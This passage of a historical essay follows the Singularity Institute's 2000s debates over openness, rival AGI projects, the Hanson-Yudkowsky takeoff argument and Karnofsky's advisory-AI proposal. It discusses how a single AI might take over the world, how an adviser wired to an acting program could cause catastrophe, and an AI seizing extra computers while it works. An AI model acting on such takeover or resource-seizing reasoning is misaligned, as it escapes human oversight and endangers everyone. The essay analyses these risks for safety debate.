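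The Institute most feared skilled programmers with good intentions and no plan for safe goals. The comparison with terrorists leaves out these rivals, who would be very good at using the code. Suppose a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of producing a fatal AGI, and outside reviewers would cut this to 5 per cent. If publication also lets three other teams finish an AGI, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance that at least one of the four goes wrong is about 31 per cent. Openness would be safer only if it created few capable rivals, or if the first good AGI could protect people from later ones. Most of the nine proposals also concern how a builder designs and teaches an AGI, and somebody who copies the code can ignore those proposals.

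Their case for speed was that AGI and its ethics should develop before computing infrastructure grew so large that people who cared little about ethics could "rush ahead with brute force approaches". Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument, fearing that cheap computing would let careless builders succeed. They concluded that everybody should start soon and in public, whereas he had wanted a careful team to finish first in private.

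### What other researchers thought

Most AI researchers had never taken part in this argument. In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel, a member of the Less Wrong forum who doubted many of the Institute's claims, asked a number of them a standard set of questions about the risks. Their answers differed widely. Legg, who had by then co-founded DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century. Michael Littman, who studied how machines learn from rewards, put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction at "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a negligible amount. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had designed a theoretical self-improving program, thought attempts to ensure that all AIs were provably friendly were doomed, because once somebody published a practical recipe, people would give their AIs all sorts of conflicting goals.

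Kruel's respondents included experts who understood the technology but disagreed widely about the danger. They were not a random sample, so their answers can't establish what the field as a whole believed. Schmidhuber's answer was more discouraging for the Institute than Littman's. A good argument might change the mind of a researcher who sees no danger, but Schmidhuber already expected conflicting goals and thought that persuading individual builders would not prevent them.

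### What persuasion had achieved

By early 2012 the Institute had changed what some AGI developers talked about. Goertzel had disputed its conclusion for more than a decade, but he now called the ethics of AGI a very important problem, used the term "Friendly AI" and published detailed proposals for making it more likely. *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (Cox, 2015) later took up his aim and argued that mainstream ethical theories were badly suited to it. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote with one of the Institute's research associates.

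There is much less evidence that the Institute changed what anyone built. OpenCog continued, its code remained public, and its goals were not yet designed for friendliness. When the Institute stopped funding OpenCog, it also lost its most direct influence over an AGI project. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* still describes promoting Friendly AI as the Institute's primary approach. But someone in its circle later listed projects it might take on, including publishing guidelines for AI researchers, which it had already done in 2001. The list also noted that whoever wrote them would have to understand every major line of AI research well enough to judge its relevance to Friendliness.

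OpenCog's developers put nobody in danger by declining to adopt the guidelines, because their system was nowhere near a superhuman AGI. But the Institute lost a chance to practise on a real program while mistakes were harmless. Yudkowsky drew a broader conclusion in a conversation on 27 October 2013. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records his view that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own and that he did not particularly expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it".

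## Other AGI projects and Hanson's doubts about a lone winner

Goertzel was the AGI developer the Institute knew best, but several others set out to build an AGI in the same decade. Peter Voss had founded and sold a business software company. Hugo de Garis evolved neural networks on special hardware, and Jeff Hawkins had invented the PalmPilot handheld computer. Sam Adams led a team at IBM, and Pei Wang had worked for Goertzel at Webmind. If the Institute was right that a small team could build an AGI, one of them might have done so. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued that a small team was unlikely to succeed, even with the right ideas.

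### Peter Voss and Adaptive A.I.

According to Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, Voss listed his first company on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, sold it, and then spent ten years studying intelligence. He founded Adaptive A.I. in 2001 and described its design the next year. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) claims that hardware and software were already adequate for building practical AGI.

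His program stored whatever it sensed as a list of numbers. A red ball, for example, might become values for colour, size, roundness and speed. The program merged a new pattern with an old one if the two were close enough, and deleted patterns that turned out not to matter. Links between patterns made related things easier to recognise, so seeing a kettle could help the program identify a cup. It learned actions from a teacher or by trying things at random, and feedback strengthened the ones that worked.

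Voss wanted to reach roughly the level of an animal before attempting language or logic. He planned three tests in simple virtual worlds. The program would watch over a building and report anything abnormal, learn to name at least a hundred objects, and find its way around a maze. He admitted that other programs had done all of this before, but his would be new in learning all three tasks without being programmed for any of them. This was a sensible test of generality. The prototype needed only an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory.

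Voss's plan depended on a much bigger assumption, that human thought needs only modest changes to an animal's brain. He cited the small genetic differences between people and higher animals and the short time in which those differences evolved. But a small change can still be very hard to find, and he had not yet built the artificial animal.

Voss also offered an explanation for why so few people were trying to build AGI. He wrote that 80 per cent of people in AI did not believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80 per cent thought human-level AI was impossible or very distant, 80 per cent of those left worked on narrow applications, and 80 per cent of the remainder had a poor theory. He called this a caricature. Taken literally, it leaves 16 researchers in every 10,000, so a small company with a good theory might have had almost no competition. But Voss mentioned that some of the doubters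 had tried to build AGI when they were young and failed, which suggests that the problem was also hard, not only neglected.

Voss called his design a seed AI and expected it eventually to understand and improve itself. He did not describe any safe goals for it, and he mentioned fear of AGI only as one reason so few people worked on it. A Lifeboat Foundation biography lists an essay by him on the Institute's Friendly AI guidelines, so he knew the Institute's views. The project he described in 2002 was careless in the Institute's sense, but not because he was unaware of the problem.

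Adaptive A.I. finished its first engine in 2008 and used it to automate companies' telephone services. This business displaced its research, and Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* quotes Voss as saying, "Our AGI research was essentially halted." He told Emerj that writing human knowledge into a program always gets good results faster and more cheaply than having it learn, so customers push a company towards narrow AI. He had warned in 2002 that commercial considerations could hijack an AGI project. In 2014 he formed a separate company to resume the research. When Intel later interviewed him, he was running Aigo.ai, which sold a chatbot to companies such as 1-800-Flowers and was still working towards AGI.

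### Artificial brains, toddlers and logic

De Garis wanted to build an artificial brain from thousands of small neural networks. At the ATR laboratory in Kyoto in the 1990s, he generated networks at random, scored each one on a simple task and bred the next generation from the best. He aimed to have a billion artificial neurons by 2001. He later moved to Belgium, the United States and finally China, where he ran the Xiamen project until he retired in 2010. He expected a terrible war over whether to build machines far more intelligent than people.

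Voss identified the lack of a single scale for measuring general intelligence as the main difficulty in evolving it. A programmer can easily score how well a network detects vertical lines, but scoring that network's contribution to a mind that does not exist yet is much harder.

Hawkins believed that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, uses one basic method for sight, hearing, language and everything else. In 2005 he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, his business partner from Palm, and the engineer Dileep George to turn this theory into software. Their program had layers of similar units. Each unit learned which patterns tend to follow one another, passed a summary up to the next layer and received predictions from it. A unit in a low layer might learn how an edge moves, and one in a higher layer how a dog walks. Numenta put its methods to practical use detecting anomalies,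 such as signs that a server is about to fail, and kept developing its theory of the cortex.

Voss thought that copying the brain was the wrong approach, much as reverse-engineering a bird is harder than building a plane. The objection applies less to Numenta, which borrowed general principles from the brain, than to CCortex, a brain simulation by Marcos Guillen's company Artificial Development. Bailey said CCortex had 20 billion neurons and 20 trillion connections, but a simulation also needs the right connections, and nobody knew what they were.

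IBM's Joshua Blue was meant to have the abilities of a three-year-old. Adams and his colleagues studied research on how children and their brains develop, then built a program that could learn about itself and a virtual environment. Adams told the 2007 Singularity Summit that a learner must balance superstition with forgetting. A child who drops a cup just before a clap of thunder may briefly connect the two, but she needs to forget the connection when the two don't occur together again. IBM could have funded a much larger effort than any of the other projects could. Bailey wrote about Joshua Blue in the past tense, so it had probably ended by then.

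Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, grew out of his 1995 doctoral thesis at Indiana University. He assumed that a mind never has enough knowledge or time, so NARS had to give the best answer it could and revise it later. Each belief had a frequency, which was the share of the evidence in its favour, and a confidence, which rose with the amount of evidence. With *n* observations, the confidence is usually *n*/(*n* + 1). If nine out of ten observed swans are white, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. If 90 out of 100 are white, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence rises to about 0.99.

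NARS was a clear theory of reasoning, which Wang developed at Temple University with students and volunteers. An open-source version, OpenNARS, is still public. But a reasoning system also needs knowledge to work with, and NARS did not by itself solve the problem of getting that knowledge from sight or ordinary language.

| Project | Method | People and money | Aim or claim | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
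| Adaptive A.I. | Patterns learned through virtual senses | Private company under Voss | AGI possible with the hardware of 2002 | Telephone automation, then the Aigo chatbot |
| De Garis's artificial brains | Evolved neural networks | Research institutes and Chinese government money | A billion neurons by 2001 | De Garis retired in 2010 |
| Numenta | Layers that learn sequences and predict | Private company under Hawkins and Dubinsky | One cortical method underlies intelligence | Anomaly detection and brain theory |
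| Joshua Blue | Learning modelled on child development | Research team at IBM | The abilities of a three-year-old | Probably over by 2007 |
| NARS | Reasoning from incomplete evidence | Wang, students and volunteers | One logic for a mind short of knowledge and time | Open-source software |

### Which of them the Institute feared

Of these projects, Yudkowsky warned most starkly about Goertzel's Novamente, and he thought de Garis far less of a threat than Goertzel. No comparable statement by him about Voss, Hawkins, Adams or Wang has come to light. Voss and Adams spoke at the Institute's 2007 summit, which suggests that it was on reasonably good terms with both. But the Institute also worked with Goertzel, so it could still have thought their success would be dangerous.

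In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky criticised unnamed AGI developers who had raised venture capital and promised returns in five years. He had once more or less convinced a developer that it wasn't enough to find the right score for an evolutionary algorithm and ignore Friendly AI. The developer exclaimed that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky considered this reaction a trap, and when he recognised his own mistakes in 2002, he avoided saying the same thing because it would have flattered his sense of importance.

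Developers also told him that if they stopped to work on safety, a project that ignored it would beat them. He thought losing the race felt real to them in a way that killing everyone did not. If each developer used the others as a reason to hurry, even projects with almost no chance of success could make the whole field more careless.

### What AGI researchers expected

In March 2009 many of these developers' peers met in Washington for AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 attendees. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations. All but four were actively researching AI.

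The survey's respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, doing third-grade schoolwork, doing Nobel-quality science, and superhuman thinking. For the Turing test, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones, but none expected superhuman AI to come before the others.

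They disagreed even more about the danger. The respondents estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity was if the first AI to pass the test came from an open-source project, the American military or a private company. Four people put the chance above 60 per cent in all three cases, though others were much less worried. Concern about AGI therefore extended beyond the Institute.

The forecasts show what AGI developers believed, but they are probably biased toward early dates, because people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it and to attend a conference about it. Suppose well-informed people's guesses were spread evenly from 2020 to 2120, with a median of 2070. If only those who guessed a date before 2050 joined the field, a survey of the field would give a median of 2035, even if everyone answered honestly.

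There is some evidence of this. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median of 2033 for predictions published by AGI researchers since 2000, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. The gap could instead mean that AGI researchers knew more, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* says this is hard to exclude. But by 2009 their projects had produced little to suggest that they did. In a 2006 poll of a different group, mostly academic AI researchers, 41 per cent thought it would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would never happen. That is a harder goal than passing the Turing test, so the two surveys are not directly comparable.

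Goertzel was also an author of the survey and had his own AGI project. This doesn't make the answers false, but 21 people from his own field can't represent AI researchers in general. The same limitation applies to a larger survey, for which he and the writer James Barrat questioned 60 people after the 2011 conference. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that nearly half of them expected AGI before 2030.

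More surprisingly, when asked to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research, the respondents moved their forecasts by only a few years. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, which would make a small team a serious contender. One disagreed and expected AGI to be built with tools developed from earlier tools, which would take time however much anyone spent. Hanson had made a similar argument four months before the conference.

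### UberTool

Hanson began from the fact that people use tools to make better tools. A more accurate lathe, for example, can make parts for a better engine, which can drive a better lathe. Sometimes a group of tools improves very quickly in this way, but the easy gains usually run out. He counted at most three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

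*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the blog posts in which Hanson developed the argument. He asked readers to imagine being investors considering a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another and plans to spend millions on improving them. It would perhaps sell a few minor patents but keep its main advances secret, using each one to make its own staff more productive. Eventually its costs would be so low that it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

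UberTool's plan has the same structure as the Institute's story of a seed AI. Hanson asked why people should believe that story about a team with an AI if they would not believe it about a team with very good tools.

His real example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to raise their own intellectual abilities, including their ability to improve computers. Engelbart recognised the potential of computers, the century's most powerful invention, before almost anyone else. He led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 they showed working versions of the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing to about a thousand computer professionals.

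A head start of this kind did not put Engelbart's team far ahead of its competitors. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have gained much even from travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. Effective tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

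Suppose a tool needs 1,000 small improvements to become really useful, and each person finds two or three a year. A secret team of 20 would find about 50 a year and take 20 years. An industry of 2,000 people who shared their results would need about ten weeks. The mouse followed roughly this course, becoming important once other companies had supplied cheap processors, good screens and software that ordinary people wanted to use. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay, illustrates Hanson's view with the progress from mechanical gears to steam engines to railways, each of which gave many other inventors something to build on.

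Engelbart is only one case, and he never planned to take over the world, but he is a much better test of the argument for a lone winner than an imaginary company is. He had the understanding, staff and working technology that the argument requires.

Hanson did not rule out a lone winner. He listed conditions that would let one competitor get far ahead, including unequal resources, designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and early wins that make later ones easier. Other conditions hold the leader back, such as leaked information, shared standards and dependence on suppliers. He noted that our own form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth. He thought farming and industry spread their benefits more widely, mainly because people could copy one another, and he expected information to go on leaking.

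The projects of the 2000s fit both sides of this list. Voss left some algorithms out of his article because they belonged to his company, so a breakthrough there might have stayed secret for a while. Goertzel published OpenCog's code, which let anyone copy it. Hanson expected that more competitors would usually mean a smaller gap between the best and the second best, while Yudkowsky saw each additional project as another chance of disaster.

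### A few deep insights

Yudkowsky replied that some insights are much larger than others. Calculus, for example, gave mathematicians a general method for a huge number of problems, not just another trick for finding the area under a curve. A few discoveries of this size about intelligence might let a small team do what thousands of small improvements could not. He required UberTool to be an innovation comparable to animal brains or human brains, and asked why its effect shouldn't be at least as large as farming's if it really looked like a much larger innovation.

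By that standard, he would have doubted most start-ups too. He said he would be highly sceptical of an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and returns on investment, because people who really believed they were about to take over the world would not act that way.

His main explanation for Engelbart's failure was that the process was not recursive enough. He defined recursivity as the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further progress. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but they still had to think with the same brains. If editing takes a tenth of a team's time, a tool that makes it instantaneous speeds the team up by only 11 per cent. An AI that did all the research could keep speeding up its own work, because it would be improving the part that did the thinking.

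This is a real difference between Engelbart's tools and a seed AI, and Hanson's example doesn't rule it out. But it applies only once the AI can do nearly all the research. Until then, its builders, like Engelbart, have to find the missing insights themselves. Eurisko, for example, still depended on Lenat to remove its bad rules. Hanson was not persuaded that AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

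Yudkowsky's other example was the human brain, which let one species outcompete all the rest. It shows that a difference in intelligence can be decisive, but it is weaker evidence that a single AI project would win. A rival company can hire an AI project's programmers, read its papers or steal its code, while chimpanzees had no way to copy the human brain.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also used "friendly" differently at first. Hanson wrote as if a competitor that dominated all the others was unfriendly by definition. He changed his wording after Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be far more powerful than any other and still treat people well. Their disagreement about whether there would be a lone winner was therefore separate from the question of what goals it would have. Even if Hanson was right to doubt a lone winner, a world of many competing AIs could turn out badly if most of their builders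 ignored the AIs' goals.

### What the two views predict

In Hanson's view, a small AGI project will usually fail even if its theory is good, because it lacks too many other parts. If it discovers something useful, other people will adopt the discovery, and there will be time to see powerful AI coming. Voss's account of his own work supports this view. He expected general intelligence to come from integrating many existing technologies rather than from a single brilliant invention, and he complained that researchers had neglected several of the technologies he needed.

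Yudkowsky thinks most small projects will also fail, because they lack the crucial insights. But a project with those insights could succeed quickly, perhaps without first producing anything that impresses outsiders. A poor record would then be less reassuring than it seems.

Both views predict many failures, so the failures are only weak evidence for one over the other. Suppose each of the five projects had a 2 per cent chance of success if Yudkowsky was right, and practically none if Hanson was. Even if Yudkowsky was right, all five would fail about 90 per cent of the time. Someone who initially considered the two views equally likely should therefore be only about 53 per cent confident in Hanson's after seeing all five fail.

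### Their chances of success by 2012

Even with that debate unsettled, an observer in 2008 could see that these projects were unlikely to reach AGI within four years. Voss had planned to start with tasks that other programs could already do and leave language and abstract thought for later. Joshua Blue had aimed for a toddler's abilities and had apparently stopped. De Garis had missed his 2001 target by a long way, Numenta's program mostly recognised patterns, and NARS could reason but had little knowledge of the world. None had shown the broad learning that a program would need before it could reach human-level ability, let alone usefully redesign itself.

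The AGI-09 survey supports a low estimate even though its respondents were optimists. If their 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020 is spread evenly over the years, only about 3 per cent falls before the end of 2012. That figure covered every project in the world, including unknown ones, and progress was more likely to come late in the period than early. A reasonable estimate for each of the five projects would have been well under 1 per cent. It should not have been zero, because nobody had a theory of how much a program still needed, and Voss kept part of his design secret.

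Bailey reported that Voss said at the 2007 summit that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years and quite likely in less than five". The five-year period ended in September 2012. The following January, IEET's *How Have Approachs to AI Changed Over the Years?* (2013) still described his company as developing its AGI engine. More than a decade later, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047.

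Voss thought AI researchers paid far too much attention to backpropagation, a method of training neural networks by tracing errors back through their connections, because it was poorly suited to continuous learning. Few people could have known in 2008 that developers would use this method, with enormous amounts of data and computing power, to train the most capable AI systems of 2026. Voss's prototype ran on one PC and did not use backpropagation, so more time alone would probably not have made it as capable as those systems.

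## Building Friendly AI first: the plan and its critics

None of the small AGI projects of the 2000s was likely to succeed by 2012, but the Institute expected that somebody eventually would, and it wanted a Friendly AI to come first. Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 that Oxford University Press published in 2008 in a book on global catastrophes. In it, he sorted ways of reducing the danger by how many people had to cooperate.

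### All, most or one group

Yudkowsky thought strategies that required everyone to cooperate were unworkable. If all the world's programmers promised never to build an AGI, for example, a single one who broke the promise could defeat the plan.

Other strategies need a majority, such as most of a country's voters or most members of the United Nations. Yudkowsky thought these could work for people who had decades to build a political movement and defeat its opponents, though most movements fail. The remaining strategies are local, meaning that one group gathers enough talent, determination and money to complete a particular task. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

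Yudkowsky thought that majority strategies, which need most but not all researchers to cooperate, might work for AI in some cases. If the first AGI couldn't do catastrophic damage by itself, and many Friendly AIs could protect people from a few bad ones, it might be enough to pass a law that made researchers report their plans for Friendliness and punished those whose AIs did harm. Some researchers would ignore the law, but the rest could contain the damage. However, if the first AGI to improve itself past some threshold could wipe out humanity, the same law would fail if even one project in a hundred disobeyed and finished first. In that case, Yudkowsky thought, a careful group had to pass the threshold before anyone else, so that its AI could stop a hostile one from appearing.

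The classification shows how much depends on a hard takeoff, since the majority strategies would become viable again in a slower one. But it also makes the local strategy look easier than it is. The careful group doesn't need its rivals to cooperate, but it needs all of them to fail until it has finished, and it has no control over that. The cost comparison is also lopsided, because a hundred million dollars would pay for an attempt, while nobody knew how much it would cost to succeed. At its 2010 revenue, the Institute would have needed 109 years to raise even that much.

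In the chapter, Yudkowsky also wrote that he would be pleased if people with augmented intelligence built a Friendly AI first, but that he would not slow down to wait for them. He argued that waiting could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier than augmentation, and that his own work would do no harm in the meantime if AI turned out to be much harder.

### Refusing to write code

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky concluded that even a group that must finish first should not rush into programming. When he understood in late 2002 what his earlier designs would have done, he decided that he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet."

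Yudkowsky found this hard partly because it lowered his standing. At AGI conferences, people respected a developer who had code, or who at least claimed to need only money to start writing it. He said the field had no place for somebody who intended to build an AGI, could not yet do so, and was trying to work out what was missing. Goertzel objected in the comments that this was theoretical AI research, which many academics did. Yudkowsky answered that those academics no longer expected to code an AGI at the end of it.

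He compared an AGI developer to somebody about to step on ground that may contain a landmine. Clever arguments for taking the step don't affect whether the mine is there. He wrote that the only rule that would have saved him in his earlier ignorance was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." When he told other developers that only a tiny fraction of the goals an AI might have were safe, they asked how he could be sure theirs wouldn't be. He thought this was like asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

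Yudkowsky's rule is a good reason not to run a program that might improve itself beyond human control, but a weaker reason not to write any code, because a program can teach its author something while being far too simple to be dangerous. One hostile commenter compared him to a man who spends his life thinking about the Great American Novel he is going to write. Nick Tarleton, another commenter, replied that this would sound much wiser if "writing a bad novel could destroy the world". The reply is fair about a finished AI, but the Institute could have tested its ideas about goals on toy programs, as novelists practice by writing short stories.

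Yudkowsky admitted that he too had once argued that careless rivals would overtake anyone who stopped to work on safety. Carl Shulman, who later worked for the Institute, thought this argument could be right, because cutting some precautions to beat a reckless enough rival can reduce the total danger. He warned that people go wrong when they apply it with bias, and a developer who badly wants to be first has an obvious bias.

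### Legg's objection

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, questioned whether the Institute's order of work made sense in his comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He understood that Yudkowsky wanted to find an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought that anybody who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that began with Friendliness was unlikely to finish first.

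Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI and AGI were not separate problems. He described Friendly AI research as AGI research with large parts of the design space ruled out as unstable, and said nobody could add "Do the right thing" to a finished machine as a module. Legg said that this did not change his point. He argued that the Institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If that made it unlikely to be first, its work was "unlikely to affect the future of humanity".

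Legg wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whoever built it. He said provably safe designs would not matter much "if we're already dead". If somebody was going to switch on a powerful AGI, he preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. When he talked to AI researchers about safety, most thought the idea was nuts, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades.

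Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter who defended Yudkowsky's position, agreed that people should use a design with a known 1 per cent chance of success if doom was otherwise 99.9 per cent likely. But he did not think anybody could reach even 1 per cent by adding safety measures to an AGI at the last minute. He compared the problem to guessing a secret key of 150 bits. Someone who knows the first 100 bits and finds ten more still has almost no chance of guessing the key, because the other 40 bits leave about a trillion possibilities. Yudkowsky liked this answer very much and recognised his own thinking in it.

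Legg's policy of improving the first AGI as much as time allows is sensible if AI safety is like car safety, where belts, brakes and better roads each save some lives. It will fail if safety is like Nesov's key, which is useless when slightly wrong, because partial work would then be worth almost nothing. Both men were guessing about which comparison was right. The Institute's 2001 guidelines included both sorts of measure. A program that pauses when it improves too fast might prevent some disasters even if other problems remained unsolved, while a slightly wrong definition of human welfare might be useless.

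Yudkowsky had another reason to hope that careless rivals would not win. He thought there was a limit to how clever a developer could be and still be careless, and he used himself as evidence. He had recognised the danger less than four months after finishing a long paper on the design of general intelligence in 2002. He hoped that anybody able to build an AGI would also recognise it in time, and called this "the last thread on which our doom now hangs."

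One man's experience is weak support for such a broad claim. A later commenter, William Quixote, pointed out that intelligent people can have different values, and cited oil executives as very able people who accept high risks to others. Institutions can also press their staff to do things they would not choose to do on their own. Yudkowsky himself had argued in 2001 that cheaper computing would steadily lower the intelligence a builder needed, so even if his limit existed, it would offer less protection every year.

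### How long to wait

Another commenter, Yvain, asked when building the AI at full speed would give a better expected result than another year of safety research. Yvain argued that a team whose design was already more likely to be Friendly than a careless rival's should keep improving it only while confident of still beating that rival.

Whether a team should build an AGI now or work on safety first depends partly on how likely careless rivals are to succeed in the meantime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AGI the team builds today has a 0.2 chance of being safe, and that twenty years of safety work would raise this to 0.8. Suppose also that careless rivals succeed at a constant rate *h* per year, and that their success is always fatal. The chance that no rival succeeds within twenty years is e^(−20*h*), so waiting gives a good outcome with probability 0.8 × e^(−20*h*). If *h* is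 1 per cent, this is about 0.65, far better than 0.2. If *h* is 10 per cent, it is about 0.11, and the team should build now. The two choices are equally good when *h* is about 6.9 per cent.

The team could also stop work partway. If the chance of a safe result rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in equal yearly steps, the team should stop when another year of work would raise that chance by a smaller proportion than the yearly risk from rivals.

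| Rivals' rate of success per year | Build now | Wait 20 years | Best time to build | Chance of a good outcome at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.65 | After 20 years | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.29 | After about 13 years | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.11 | After about 3 years | 0.21 |
| 15% | 0.20 | 0.04 | Now | 0.20 |

Waiting was the better choice under the AGI developers' own forecasts. The median forecast in the AGI-09 survey gave an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 2.2 per cent a year. Even if every such success were careless and fatal, waiting twenty years would give a good outcome about half the time. Legg's objection is strongest if safety takes much longer than twenty years. If the same improvement took sixty years, the break-even rate would fall to 2.3 per cent, almost the same as the survey's rate.

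Nesov's key corresponds to a different change in the numbers. If an AGI built today has only a 0.001 chance of being safe, waiting twenty years is better unless rivals succeed at a rate above 33 per cent a year. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Legg was therefore about how much a partly solved safety problem is worth, not only how fast rivals were moving.

The example assumes that the first AGI determines the outcome, which Hanson doubted, and that an unsafe one kills everyone no matter who builds it. It also treats the rivals' rate as constant, though cheaper computing would tend to raise it. The least realistic assumption for 2008 is that the team could build an AGI immediately. The Institute could not, so it would not have lost the 0.2 by waiting. Its choice was how to use its time until somebody could build one.

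The team could follow Legg's suggestion and help rivals make their AGI safer. If rivals succeed at a rate of 10 per cent a year, they have an 86 per cent chance of finishing within twenty years. Raising the chance that a rival's AGI is safe from zero to 10 per cent would then add almost 9 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, nearly as much as the 11 points that the team's own design offers. At a rate of 1 per cent, the same help would add less than 2 points. Helping rivals is therefore worth most when they are close to success, provided they will listen.

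### The plan on paper

In a video first posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". He summed up the founders' reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." But the strategic plan that the Singularity Institute published that August included no step for building anything.

The Institute's plan has three core strategies: solving open research problems in Friendly AI theory, attracting people and money, and running the organisation better. The first includes visiting universities and mathematics contests to find researchers. The second covers the Singularity Summit, which drew about 1,000 people a year, and Less Wrong, the web forum where the Institute recruited supporters. Much of the third is routine administration, such as publishing audited accounts and giving every employee a job description.

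The Institute said that if donations stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and then return to Friendly AI research. If donations grew by $500,000 a year, it would hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme for gifted young mathematicians and offer prizes for solving important problems.

None of this contradicts the video, because a group that refuses to write code before it has a theory must start with the theory and the people. But an organisation that expected a rival to finish soon would hardly have let its main researcher spend his time on books about rationality. The Institute behaved as if it had decades, which was reasonable if *h* was low.

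### Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether research done so early would be of any use. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a discussion and about a month of emails on the subject. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, defended the Institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also joined the call.

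Tallinn thought the Institute's greatest contribution was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to produce more tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that shut down an AGI if its behaviour strayed from what its makers expected. Karnofsky said this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, so he thought about it as a patient with a terminal disease would. Even if it was not the ideal time to look for a cure, doing nothing was much worse.

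Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what people imagined that their attempts to defuse it were the most likely thing to set it off. He thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to whatever happened. Karnofsky thought people might understand a bomb too poorly for their ideas to help the bomb squad when it came, in which case they should work on something else. This criticism goes further than Legg's warning about missing important things, because Legg still wanted researchers to work on the safety of actual designs.

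Karnofsky's main alternative was an AI that only gives advice. In his brief sketch, the program works out what its user wants, predicts the result of each possible action on a list, and displays the best one with an explanation. He compared it to Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. If people understood prediction well enough to write the central function themselves, such a program could become superhuman almost overnight without changing its own code.

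Tallinn doubted that the program would remain an adviser. Somebody could connect it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly asked it for the best action and then carried that action out. If the master program's goal was to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, the adviser would find messages to send over the internet that achieved this. A careless owner would also be tempted to ask the program how to improve itself. Tallinn also asked what would stop the program from causing harm, for instance by taking over more computers, while it searched for the answer to a very hard question.

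Karnofsky agreed that the program would be extremely dangerous, but mainly because of what its owner might do with it. A greedy person could use it to design superweapons, and even a week's head start might be enough to take control of the world. He thought research on Friendliness would not prevent this, because such a person would not use it. A well-meaning owner would need other people to keep him in check, which is a political problem. Karnofsky therefore agreed with the Institute that a small lead could be decisive, but thought it was working on the wrong problem. Tallinn's best answer was that the research made it more likely that a Friendly AI would exist before anyone had such a program, so the argument again depended on whether the Institute could finish first.

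Some of Karnofsky's guesses have aged badly. He thought connecting an adviser to something that acts on its advice was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but companies now do this routinely, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. He also expected people to write the crucial algorithm themselves, whereas the most capable systems of 2026 learned most of what they can do from data. But these systems did not arise from a program rewriting its own source code either, and Karnofsky looks more perceptive in having warned that the Institute was preparing for one very specific kind of takeoff and that later tools and discoveries might make its work irrelevant.

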